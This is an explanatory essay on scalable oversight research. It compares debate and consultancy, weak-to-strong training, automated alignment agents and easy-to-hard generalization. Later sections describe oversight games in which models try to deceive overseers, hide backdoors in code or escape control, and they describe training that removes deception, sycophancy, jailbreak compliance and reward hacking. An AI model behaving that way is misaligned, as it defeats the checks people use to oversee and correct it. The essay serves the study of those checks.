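Kenton and colleagues call random-role consultancy a weak baseline because half the time the judge hears only the wrong side. They therefore also studied open consultancy, in which the consultant defends the answer it would have chosen. In open debate, one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other argues against it. The strong model chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a withheld article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions.

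With open roles, consultancy gave more accurate judgments than debate when the article was withheld. On the other tasks, the two were about equally accurate with the strongest judge, and debate was less accurate with weaker judges. But judges caught the strong model's mistakes much more often in debate, though they also rejected more of its correct answers.

So the better method depends on how often the strong model is right. Suppose that in consultancy the judge is right on 95% of the questions the strong model gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, and in debate the figures are 85% and 50%. These invented numbers have the same pattern as the results.

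| Questions the strong model gets right | Judge's accuracy, open consultancy | Judge's accuracy, open debate |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 86.0% | 80.8% |
| 71% | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| 50% | 57.5% | 67.5% |

The two methods tie when the strong model is right on 75% of questions. On an uncheckable task nobody knows that percentage, so an experimenter would not know which method to use, even if they trusted every number in the example.

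### Scoring the incentive to tell the truth

We can avoid this dependence by measuring what a method rewards. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose the agent score difference, or ASD:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

In the chess experiment, the ASD compares the judge's probability for the true answer after an agent has argued for it with the judge's probability for the false answer after an agent has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate runs and need not add up to one. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29. If the judge believes whatever the agent says, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is 0, no matter how honest the agent is.

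In the invented example, a consultant persuades the judge of a right answer 95% of the time and of a wrong one 80% of the time. If we treat these rates as the judge's probabilities, consultancy has an ASD of 0.17. For debate, the rates are 85% and 50%, which give an ASD of 0.53. Debate has the higher ASD whether the strong model is right on 50% of questions or on 88%. ASD is useful for choosing a training method, where the worry is that a model will learn to say whatever earns the most reward. Accuracy is still the right measure for someone who only wants the most accurate answers from today's model.

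Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school maths problems. The judge was GPT-4o-mini without a calculator, while the agents sometimes had one. Debate did best. A judge that read a single argument and could not ask questions, which the researchers compare to RLHF, did no better than a judge that ignored the agent. Consultancy did worse than both, and they suspect that talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate.

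Kenton and colleagues had found that debate gave little or no benefit over an unaided judge on text questions where no information was withheld from the judge. One set of those questions came from the same collection of maths problems. The calculator or the choice of judge may explain the difference, but the newer result comes from only 100 questions and one judge, which isn't enough to settle it.

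Calculating the ASD still requires trusted labels, because the experimenter has to know which answer is true. It also relies on models that argue for a false answer when told to, and a model that had learned to deceive without being told to might argue differently. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods might do well in such experiments only in domains where correct answers are available.

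### A different winner in each setting

The ranking of methods changes more clearly in the weak-to-strong experiments. Burns and colleagues found that a different method improved most on naive finetuning in each of their three settings. On language tasks it was encouraging the student to trust its own confident answers, on chess puzzles it was training through intermediate model sizes, and on reward modelling it was extra training on unlabeled text.

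The confidence method changes what the student tries to match during training. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, becomes

loss = (1 − α) × (mismatch with the supervisor's label) + α × (mismatch with the student's own answer, rounded to yes or no)

where α is the weight on the student's own answer. Suppose the student thinks a statement is 90% likely to be true and the supervisor says 30%. Naive finetuning pulls the student towards 30%, so its answer may change to no. With α at 0.5, the student's own answer counts as 100%, and the combined target is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 100% = 65%. The student becomes less sure but still answers yes.

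This helps if the student was right, but preserves the student's mistake if the supervisor was right. It should therefore help most when the student knows much more than the supervisor, as Burns and colleagues found. It raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but did slightly worse than naive finetuning with smaller students. It also made no difference or hurt performance on some individual datasets.

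The extra training on unlabeled text raised PGR in reward modelling by roughly 10 to 20 points. The student learned to predict the text of conversations, including the replies that people had ranked worst, without seeing which replies people preferred. Burns and colleagues warn that people or stronger models had written some of these replies, so the student may have learned things from them that a weak supervisor could not have taught it.

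Testing only on language tasks would have led researchers to rank the confidence method first and dismiss intermediate model sizes, which gave only small improvements on those tasks. That ranking would have been wrong for chess.

The ranking of methods can also change as models grow. In a side experiment on seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues put five examples labelled by the weak supervisor in the student's prompt instead of finetuning the student on weak labels. With small students, this did much worse than naive finetuning. With the largest students, it was competitive and sometimes better, although finetuning with the confidence method generally still did better than prompting.

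### Two ways the students differ from superhuman models

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiment and the supervision of superhuman models. Both could change the methods' ranking as well as their scores.

Future models will probably copy people's mistakes more easily than the students in weak-to-strong experiments copied a small model's. Naive finetuning may therefore look better in these experiments than it would with people as supervisors. The confidence method, which reinforces the student's own confident answers, might look better too, because those answers will include the supervisor's mistakes if the student learns them early in training. Burns and colleagues initially tested artificial supervisors whose errors were easier or harder to copy. Naive finetuning worked better when the errors were hard to copy, and the confidence method could still help when they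 were easy. These results are reassuring, though artificial errors may not resemble people's.

The other difference is what the student saw before the experiment. The GPT-4 family had probably read people's good answers to questions like some of those in the language tasks, so supervision only had to bring out what the student had already seen. A superhuman model will have seen no examples of superhuman answers, and whatever it knows beyond human level may be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues suspect that this difference inflates the results of prompting more than those of finetuning, because prompting should work best on tasks that resemble text the model has already seen. If so, prompting might no longer do well with the largest students when the task is new to everyone.

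"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" reports one partial check on whether its results depend on labels leaking in through pretraining. In its image experiment with AlexNet as the supervisor, the students had learned from pictures without any labels, and they still clearly outperformed the supervisor. But the experiment did not compare the improved methods, so it shows only that weak supervision can work without such leakage.

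### Methods that the agents carried to new tasks

In Wen and colleagues' April 2026 study, agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on the chat task, and the researchers then tried the agents' two best methods on maths and coding. According to Anthropic's summary, the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, still twice the human-tuned baseline's score. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but worsened performance on coding.

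The best method lost half its score on coding but still came first, so its ranking carried over. The second-best method failed on coding, so a developer who picked it using only chat and maths data would have chosen badly. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the method's heavy reliance on the student's answers before training, which were much worse on code than on maths. An experimenter without trusted labels for code could not have measured how poor those answers were.

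The researchers also tried one idea on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using a dataset of chat preferences. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method. But according to the full write-up, it scored 0.78 on the original chat task, where at least one other method scored 0.93. If the write-up is right, the 0.97 method has no published result on a production model.

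The idea treats each weak label as unreliable evidence and corrects it as follows:

1. The untrained student compares the two chat replies under several wordings, which gives an estimate of which reply is better and how sure the student is.
2. The method estimates how often the supervisor is wrong on questions of each kind, for example those where the supervisor is unsure.
3. Bayes' rule combines the two estimates into a corrected label.
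4. The student trains on the corrected labels, and the method repeats the estimates with the trained student.

Suppose the student thinks reply A is 70% likely to be the better one, and the supervisor, who is right 60% of the time, prefers B. The chance that A is better is then

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

and the method changes the label to A. If the student is only 52% sure, the same calculation gives 0.42 and the label stays as B. Wen and colleagues report something like the second case for Sonnet 4, whose preferences between the replies were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect that they asked the model in the wrong way, since they tried only a forced choice between A and B and never let it reason first. That may well be true, but it means the method depends on a good way of questioning each new model, and without trusted labels a developer would struggle to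 know whether they had found one.

Anthropic concludes in its summary that such agents tend to exploit opportunities particular to their models and datasets. Wen and colleagues add that ideas that work on small models may fail on large ones, and vice versa. For instance, approaches using reinforcement learning mostly failed in their study but might work with more capable models.

### The August 2026 study, where gains held up

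A later study by an overlapping team had more success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

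For each behaviour, the agents had three to five benchmarks to improve on, and could see their scores but not the test examples. Each benchmark score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the trained model had closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product).

Suppose one method covers 90%, 90% and 10% of the distance on three benchmarks, and another covers 50% on each. The first has the higher ordinary average, 63% to 50%, but the second has the higher geometric mean, 50% to 43%. Using the geometric mean therefore gave the agents a reason to look for methods that worked on every benchmark. They also had to keep the model's general abilities intact, as measured by tests of knowledge, maths and instruction-following.

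The best methods covered between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success) of the distance. Chen and colleagues then tested whether the gains held elsewhere:

- **A held-out benchmark.** For each behaviour the agents never saw or heard of one further benchmark. The top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten behaviours.
- **An automated audit.** In Petri, a language model plays out conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The agents' methods scored better than the untrained model for almost every behaviour and conversation length.
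- **Larger models.** Repeating the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large preserved the gains.

These results are encouraging, but they compare the methods only with a model that had no such training. A method that wins on checkable tasks could beat that model elsewhere too and still do worse there than a rival method. The study does include some evidence that the ranking carries over, since methods that scored higher on the agents' benchmarks also tended to do better in the Petri audit. In another test, Chen and colleagues made agents accept only unusual ideas. The resulting methods matched or beat the ordinary ones on the benchmarks, but in the Petri audit they did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

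The design probably explains part of the difference from April, when the agents searched on one chat task. When Chen and colleagues let agents improve on a single benchmark, the result did not generalise. Agents can improve on a single benchmark with any trick that works on it, but a trick that works on four benchmarks built by different people is more likely to involve the behaviour itself.

In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it had covered 65% of the distance to a perfect Petri score with only about 2,400 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8 covered 72%. This is close to the situation weak-to-strong research is preparing for. However, Sonnet 5 used Petri scores to guide its search, so the 65% is probably somewhat inflated.

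Chen and colleagues say that their results cover only failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

### Checkable tasks are not a random sample

Researchers who study transfer use domains where someone can supply the answers, and whatever makes those answers available also affects which methods work. For example, a method that looks for a single counterexample may rank first in code, maths and logic but find none to point to in a research plan. Adding more coding or maths benchmarks would not reveal this failure.

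Bowkis and colleagues describe a range from crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as right, to fuzzy ones, where the criteria are unclear. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People usually recognise good prose even though they can't define it, which probably explains why models trained on human feedback write well. So a method's success on writing is weak evidence about how it will do in the cases that worry Bowkis and colleagues, where human judgment is systematically wrong. One such case is judging how much evidence a set of safety experiments provides about how a model will behave after release.

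Training adds to the difference between checkable tasks and others. A test suite rejects a faulty program whether or not a person would have noticed the fault. If the reward is a person's approval, training removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. A method that produces a reliable coding agent could therefore produce a research agent whose remaining mistakes are the hardest for reviewers to see.

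Bowkis and colleagues explain why testing in as many domains as possible may help less than it seems to. They give the example of ten research papers that each suggest a new AI model is safe. If all ten depend on the same unproven assumption, they provide much less evidence than ten independent papers would.

The same applies to tests of transfer, which can't show that a method works everywhere if all the test domains have precise answers. Suppose a researcher thinks a method is equally likely to work everywhere or only where answers are precise, and it then passes tests in ten new domains, all with precise answers. A limited method would pass these tests as often as a general one, so the researcher should still be at 50%. If the researcher instead assumed that a general method passes each test 90% of the time and a limited one only 60%, each pass would multiply the odds by 1.5. Ten passes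 would multiply them by about 58, leaving the researcher wrongly 98% confident that the method works everywhere.

### The case for optimism

Some rankings of methods have stayed the same across tasks. Debate beat random-role consultancy in every type of task Kenton and colleagues tested, and in Elasky and colleagues' experiments on code and puzzles it either beat open consultancy or did not differ significantly from it. In the April study, the agents' best method beat the human-tuned baseline by a wide margin in all three domains. Differences this large should be more likely to hold in a new domain than the small ones between most published methods, though nobody seems to have measured how much more likely.

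The August study also suggests that researchers can improve their chances by selecting methods on several dissimilar benchmarks. Some also hope that training models on a wide enough range of checkable tasks will make them good at the rest. Bowkis and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for a version of this view. They doubt that it holds where human feedback is unreliable, and they think models do well on fuzzy tasks such as writing for a simpler reason, which is that people could supervise those tasks all along.

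A developer choosing between three methods only needs the best one on the proxy tasks to be at least a reasonable choice on the real task, so the claim about order doesn't have to be true in general. But the April study's second-best method was good in two domains and harmful in a third, and a developer would not discover that kind of harm on a task they couldn't check.

Bowkis and colleagues propose substitute tasks for hard-to-supervise research, with answers that somebody knows. One option is fuzzy questions that specialists find easy to judge and everyone else finds hard, which extends sandwiching to the kind of task Cotra originally had in mind. Another is research completed after the model's training data ends, so the model has to judge a plan or result without knowing how it turned out.

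An experimenter could use such stand-ins to test the claim about order more directly than anyone has so far, by ranking five oversight methods on maths, code and games, then having non-specialists use the same methods on fuzzier questions, such as which of two experiments gave the more informative result. If nine of the ten pairs of methods kept their order, that would be good evidence that rankings carry over from checkable questions to fuzzy ones. If only five did, the rankings from maths and code would predict the order no better than chance. Specialists can still answer these fuzzy questions, so the result would not show what happens to the order on questions that are too hard for them.

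## Can results on easier tasks be extrapolated to harder ones?

An experimenter can also stay within one domain and raise the difficulty. Exam questions, chess puzzles and programming problems come in levels, and people can usually label the lower levels even when they can't label the top ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if skill carried over predictably from easy tasks to hard ones, developers would not need to evaluate the hard ones.

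An experiment to test this has five steps:

1. Sort the questions in one domain by difficulty.
2. Supervise the student only on the easy levels.
3. Keep the trusted labels for the harder levels hidden, and use them only for scoring.
4. At each harder level, measure the shortfall, which is the ceiling minus the student's score.
5. Plot the shortfall against difficulty and continue the curve past the last level that anyone can label.

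### Easy training questions and hard test questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, used four sets of questions: school science, high-school and college science and maths, general-knowledge puzzles, and maths word problems. They sorted the questions by seven measures of difficulty, such as school grade, an expert's rating and the number of reasoning steps. Then they compared three versions of a model on the hard questions: one that had seen solved easy questions, one that had seen solved hard questions, and one that had seen neither. Their measure resembles PGR, with the untrained model in place of the weak supervisor:

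supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

If the untrained model scores 40% on hard questions, the model trained on easy questions scores 54%, and the one trained on hard questions scores 60%, then training on easy questions recovers 14 of the 20 points gained by training on hard ones, or 70%. Because the labels on the easy questions are correct, this measures the effect of difficulty separately from the effect of a supervisor's mistakes.

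With only eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70B recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on the main difficulty measures. Training on easy questions sometimes gave higher scores on hard questions than training on hard questions did, as in one test where 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

Hase and colleagues also tested larger differences in difficulty by making the training questions easier while keeping the test questions at college level. With high-school examples, the model did about as well on college questions as it did with college examples. With eighth-grade examples it recovered 74% of the performance gap, and with third-grade examples 57%. But an overseer of superhuman models has the opposite problem, because the real tasks get harder while the training questions stay at the level people can label.

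Hase and colleagues think that a few easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has, such as college science from the textbooks it read. They don't claim to have taught the model new skills. They warn that the result may not extend to questions that nobody can label reliably, such as open scientific problems, and that the models may have memorised some of the test answers.

### Training a grader on easy problems

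Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, reasoned that judging a solution is easier than writing one, so a judge's skill might carry over better to harder problems. They used competition maths problems with five official difficulty levels and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. They trained a grader, a model that predicts whether each step of a solution is correct, on those easy levels. The grader then scored a student model's attempts at problems of every level, and those scores served as the reward in reinforcement learning.

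The table shows the accuracy (%) of a student with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked solutions to easy problems | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Worked solutions to problems of all levels | 51.7 | 13.7 | 31.4 |
| Easy solutions, then rewards from the easy-trained grader | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |

Sun and colleagues stress that a student with human supervision only on easy problems had a higher overall score than one trained on every level. But their percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems were hard, and that the grader's rewards helped the student solve 23 more easy problems and only three more hard ones. Chance could explain the gain on hard problems. They also chose when to stop training by accuracy on a validation set that covered all five levels, so trusted labels for hard problems influenced the final student.

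Using the grader to choose among many attempts worked better. Weighting votes by the grader's scores beat a plain majority vote by a larger margin on the harder problems. On programming problems, the researchers trained a grader on introductory exercises and used it to pick the best of 16 programs written by a larger student. Average accuracy rose by 12 points on introductory problems, but by only 6.4 on interview-level problems and 1.5 on competition problems.

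Burns and colleagues reported a less encouraging result in an appendix to their 2023 paper. Each chess puzzle on Lichess has an Elo rating based on how often people solve it. The researchers trained models on correct answers to puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300, then tested them on puzzles of every rating. Training raised average accuracy and often helped on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, the models did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse, which the average alone would not show.

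Burns and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to judge which of two language questions was easier, and built difficulty ratings from its answers. Models trained on the easiest 30% did very well on the rest, but the researchers warn that noise in the ratings may have inflated this result. If the ratings were pure noise, the "easy" and "hard" sets would contain the same mix of questions, and training on either would work equally well.

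### What the 2025 and 2026 studies changed

That warning applies to the human measures too. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, replaced them with a measure based on which questions models get wrong. They collected the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks and fitted a standard formula from educational testing, in which a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

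1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals a task's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. Human measures of difficulty barely matched difficulty for models. On one set of maths problems, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of −0.08 with difficulty for models, and on a set of expert-level exam questions, those with longer answers tended to be slightly easier.

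Kordi and colleagues then split each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups of similar difficulty and less as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, models sometimes did worse than before training, as in the chess experiment. No single training group, easy or hard, gave consistent gains across the whole range.

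This weakens the conclusion of Hase and colleagues but does not refute it. Their models did worse on the harder questions by every measure of difficulty, so the measures were not pure noise, and they used at most 320 training examples to bring out existing knowledge. Kordi and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning throughout, and the training method appears to matter. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) reports that every method tested except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on hard instances after training only on easy ones, and that a form of reinforcement learning did best. A typical test was to train on three-step plans and evaluate on five-step plans. But the gain was close to zero or negative when the same procedure appeared in a different representation.

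Other results from reinforcement learning are less encouraging. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained a separate model on each of five difficulty levels. Models trained on the top levels could also solve the easy problems, but models trained on the easy levels failed on the harder ones. *POPE* (2026) trained a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 easy ones. Adding the easy problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model levelled off at a lower score than one trained on the hard problems alone.

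*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) may explain some of these disagreements. It uses 40 programs that generate maths problems and compute the answers, so neither the difficulty nor the label depends on a person. The experimenter makes a problem harder by increasing a number, such as the size of a matrix or the number of corners of a polygon. Reinforcement learning on simple versions improved results on versions of medium complexity, but the gains then levelled off. Training on separate skills helped little with problems that combined them, and models showed little or no improvement on problems that needed a new approach.

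For example, a student can count the five-letter words it can make from three c's, two a's and two t's by going through the cases. As the words get longer, the number of cases grows, and it is better to count too many words and then subtract the impossible ones. A student that has mastered short words has learned a method that becomes impractical for longer ones, so its scores on short words are weak evidence of where it will fail.

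The optimistic findings of 2024 therefore hold only in a narrower form. Supervision on easy questions can help with questions one or two difficulty levels higher, particularly with reinforcement learning and when the same method still solves the problem. The later work provides no evidence that it helps with arbitrarily harder questions.

### Oversight skill as a function of general ability

Difficulty can also rise because the overseen model gets stronger. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of many strengths play games in which one side tries to deceive or escape and the other, the overseer, tries to stop it. From the results they gave each model one Elo rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The overseer's chance of winning is

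1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

They then plotted these game ratings against general ability, measured by Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected the curve to be flat below some minimum ability, where a model can't play at all, then to rise in a straight line until the model plays as well as the game allows, and then to be flat again.

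A counting game shows why the curve is flat at the top. Two players take turns raising a count by one to four, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who reaches 16 will win, because the opponent can then reach only 17 to 20. The same reasoning applies to 11, 6 and 1, so the first player can win by saying 1. A model that has found this rule can't play better by becoming more capable. The ratings of model-written programs for this game followed the expected curve, with some deviations among the weaker models.

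In the four oversight games, the slopes differed:

| Game | The overseer's job | Change as general ability rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers must find the secret killer among six players | Both sides improve, the overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The judge improves, the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Both improve, the opponent faster | 10.0% |
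| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a narrated simulation | The overseer improves, the opponent hardly changes | 9.4% |

The last column shows the projected chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points more able than the first overseer. On Chatbot Arena, people would prefer that model's answer to the overseer's about ten times in eleven. Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest figure, but it is hardly better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. The debate pattern also came from a set of questions about common misconceptions. On another set, neither judges nor debaters improved much with general ability.

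Success rates fell further as the overseen systems got stronger, with debate's leveling off near 50%. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were better at writing working backdoors, but these were no more likely to fool the overseer than weaker models' working backdoors.

### Chains of overseers

The projected rates already include the benefit of a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. This resembles training through intermediate model sizes, except that oversight has to succeed at every step. Engels and colleagues multiply the success rates of the steps and choose the number of steps that gives the best result.

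Suppose that one point of general ability is worth one point of game rating to either side, and that the overseer has a 400-point advantage when both sides are equally able. The system it must oversee is 400 points more able. If the overseer faces that system directly, the two advantages cancel and it succeeds 50% of the time. With one model in between, each link spans 200 points, so the overseer in each link is 200 points ahead and succeeds 76% of the time. Both links must succeed, so the chain succeeds 0.76 × 0.76, or 58%, of the time. With four links, each link succeeds 85% of the time, but the whole chain succeeds only 52% of the time.

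A chain of overseers doesn't help when the game doesn't favour the overseer. If the overseer had no advantage at equal ability, direct oversight would succeed 9% of the time, and adding a model in between would lower this to about 6%.

Engels and colleagues treat the links as independent, although a mistake in one could make mistakes in the next more likely. The opponents misbehave only because they were told to. Engels and colleagues also assume in their projections that the straight lines continue, which leaves out the upper flat stretch of their own curve. If overseers stop improving before their opponents do, true success rates will be lower than projected. If opponents stop first, as they may have done in debate, the projections could be too pessimistic.

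### A line that fits five levels and fails at the sixth

The lower flat stretch can make extrapolation over difficulty fail in the same way, because harder questions raise the minimum ability the supervisor needs. In this invented example, a supervisor labels yes-or-no questions at six levels of difficulty, and a student trains on the labels at each level. The experimenter has trusted labels for only the first five.

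| Level | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 96% | 98% | 2 points |
| 2 | 82% | 92% | 96% | 4 points |
| 3 | 74% | 88% | 94% | 6 points |
| 4 | 66% | 84% | 92% | 8 points |
| 5 | 58% | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| 6, projected | – | 76% | 88% | 12 points |
| 6, actual | 50% | 50% | 88% | 38 points |

The shortfall grows by exactly two points per level, so the experimenter projects 12 points at level 6. PGR also looks steady, falling only from 0.75 to 0.69 over the five levels. But at level 6 the supervisor can no longer do the task and is guessing.

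The student did well at level 5 because a label that is right 58% of the time still carries some information. If the supervisor's mistakes are scattered at random, they cancel out over enough examples. Labels that are right 50% of the time carry no information, so more examples don't help and the student ends up guessing too.

The usual error bars would not have shown how far off the projection for level 6 was. If chance typically moves each measured shortfall by 1.5 points, the textbook formula gives the projection a typical error of about 1.6 points. The actual error is 26 points, which the formula underestimates because it assumes that the line continues.

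### When a projection is defensible

A plot of the supervisor's accuracy would also have shown it falling eight points per level and reaching 50% at level 6. To project a curve, it helps to know what causes the shortfall and where that cause stops acting or another takes over. Here the cause is noise in the labels, which more data can no longer fix once the supervisor is guessing. In the counting game, skill stops rising once a player knows the winning numbers. For most oversight methods, nobody has an explanation this precise.

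The curve also has to predict scores on levels the experimenter did not use to fit it. With ten labelled levels, they could fit the curve to the first five and write down predictions for the other five before looking at those scores. Fixing the shape of the curve beforehand also matters, since several curves may fit five points equally well and diverge at the eighth. If the predictions hold at all five hidden levels, projecting one or two levels past the tenth is reasonable. Projecting ten levels past it would extrapolate much further than the test did.

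Finally, the scale of difficulty must continue past human ability. If difficulty means the share of people who fail a question, every question that nobody can solve has the same difficulty, so the scale can't rank such questions. The measure used by Kordi and colleagues doesn't depend on human success, but it needs an answer key to show which models were right. The settings in the *OMEGA* problems vary difficulty without testing people or models, although a larger matrix may be only more tedious for a model, not harder.

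Chess endings would allow a strict test of extrapolation past human competence. Tablebases show how many moves each win takes, from one to more than 500, and that number can serve as the measure of difficulty. An experimenter could measure an oversight method's success rate on wins of up to 50 moves, project it for wins of 100, 200 and 400 moves, and check the projections against the tablebases, whose labels are certain. If the projections failed, that would show that even a smooth curve in a precisely defined domain can't be trusted far beyond its last point. If they held, the result would be harder to apply elsewhere, because there is no similar measure of how difficult a research plan is to judge.
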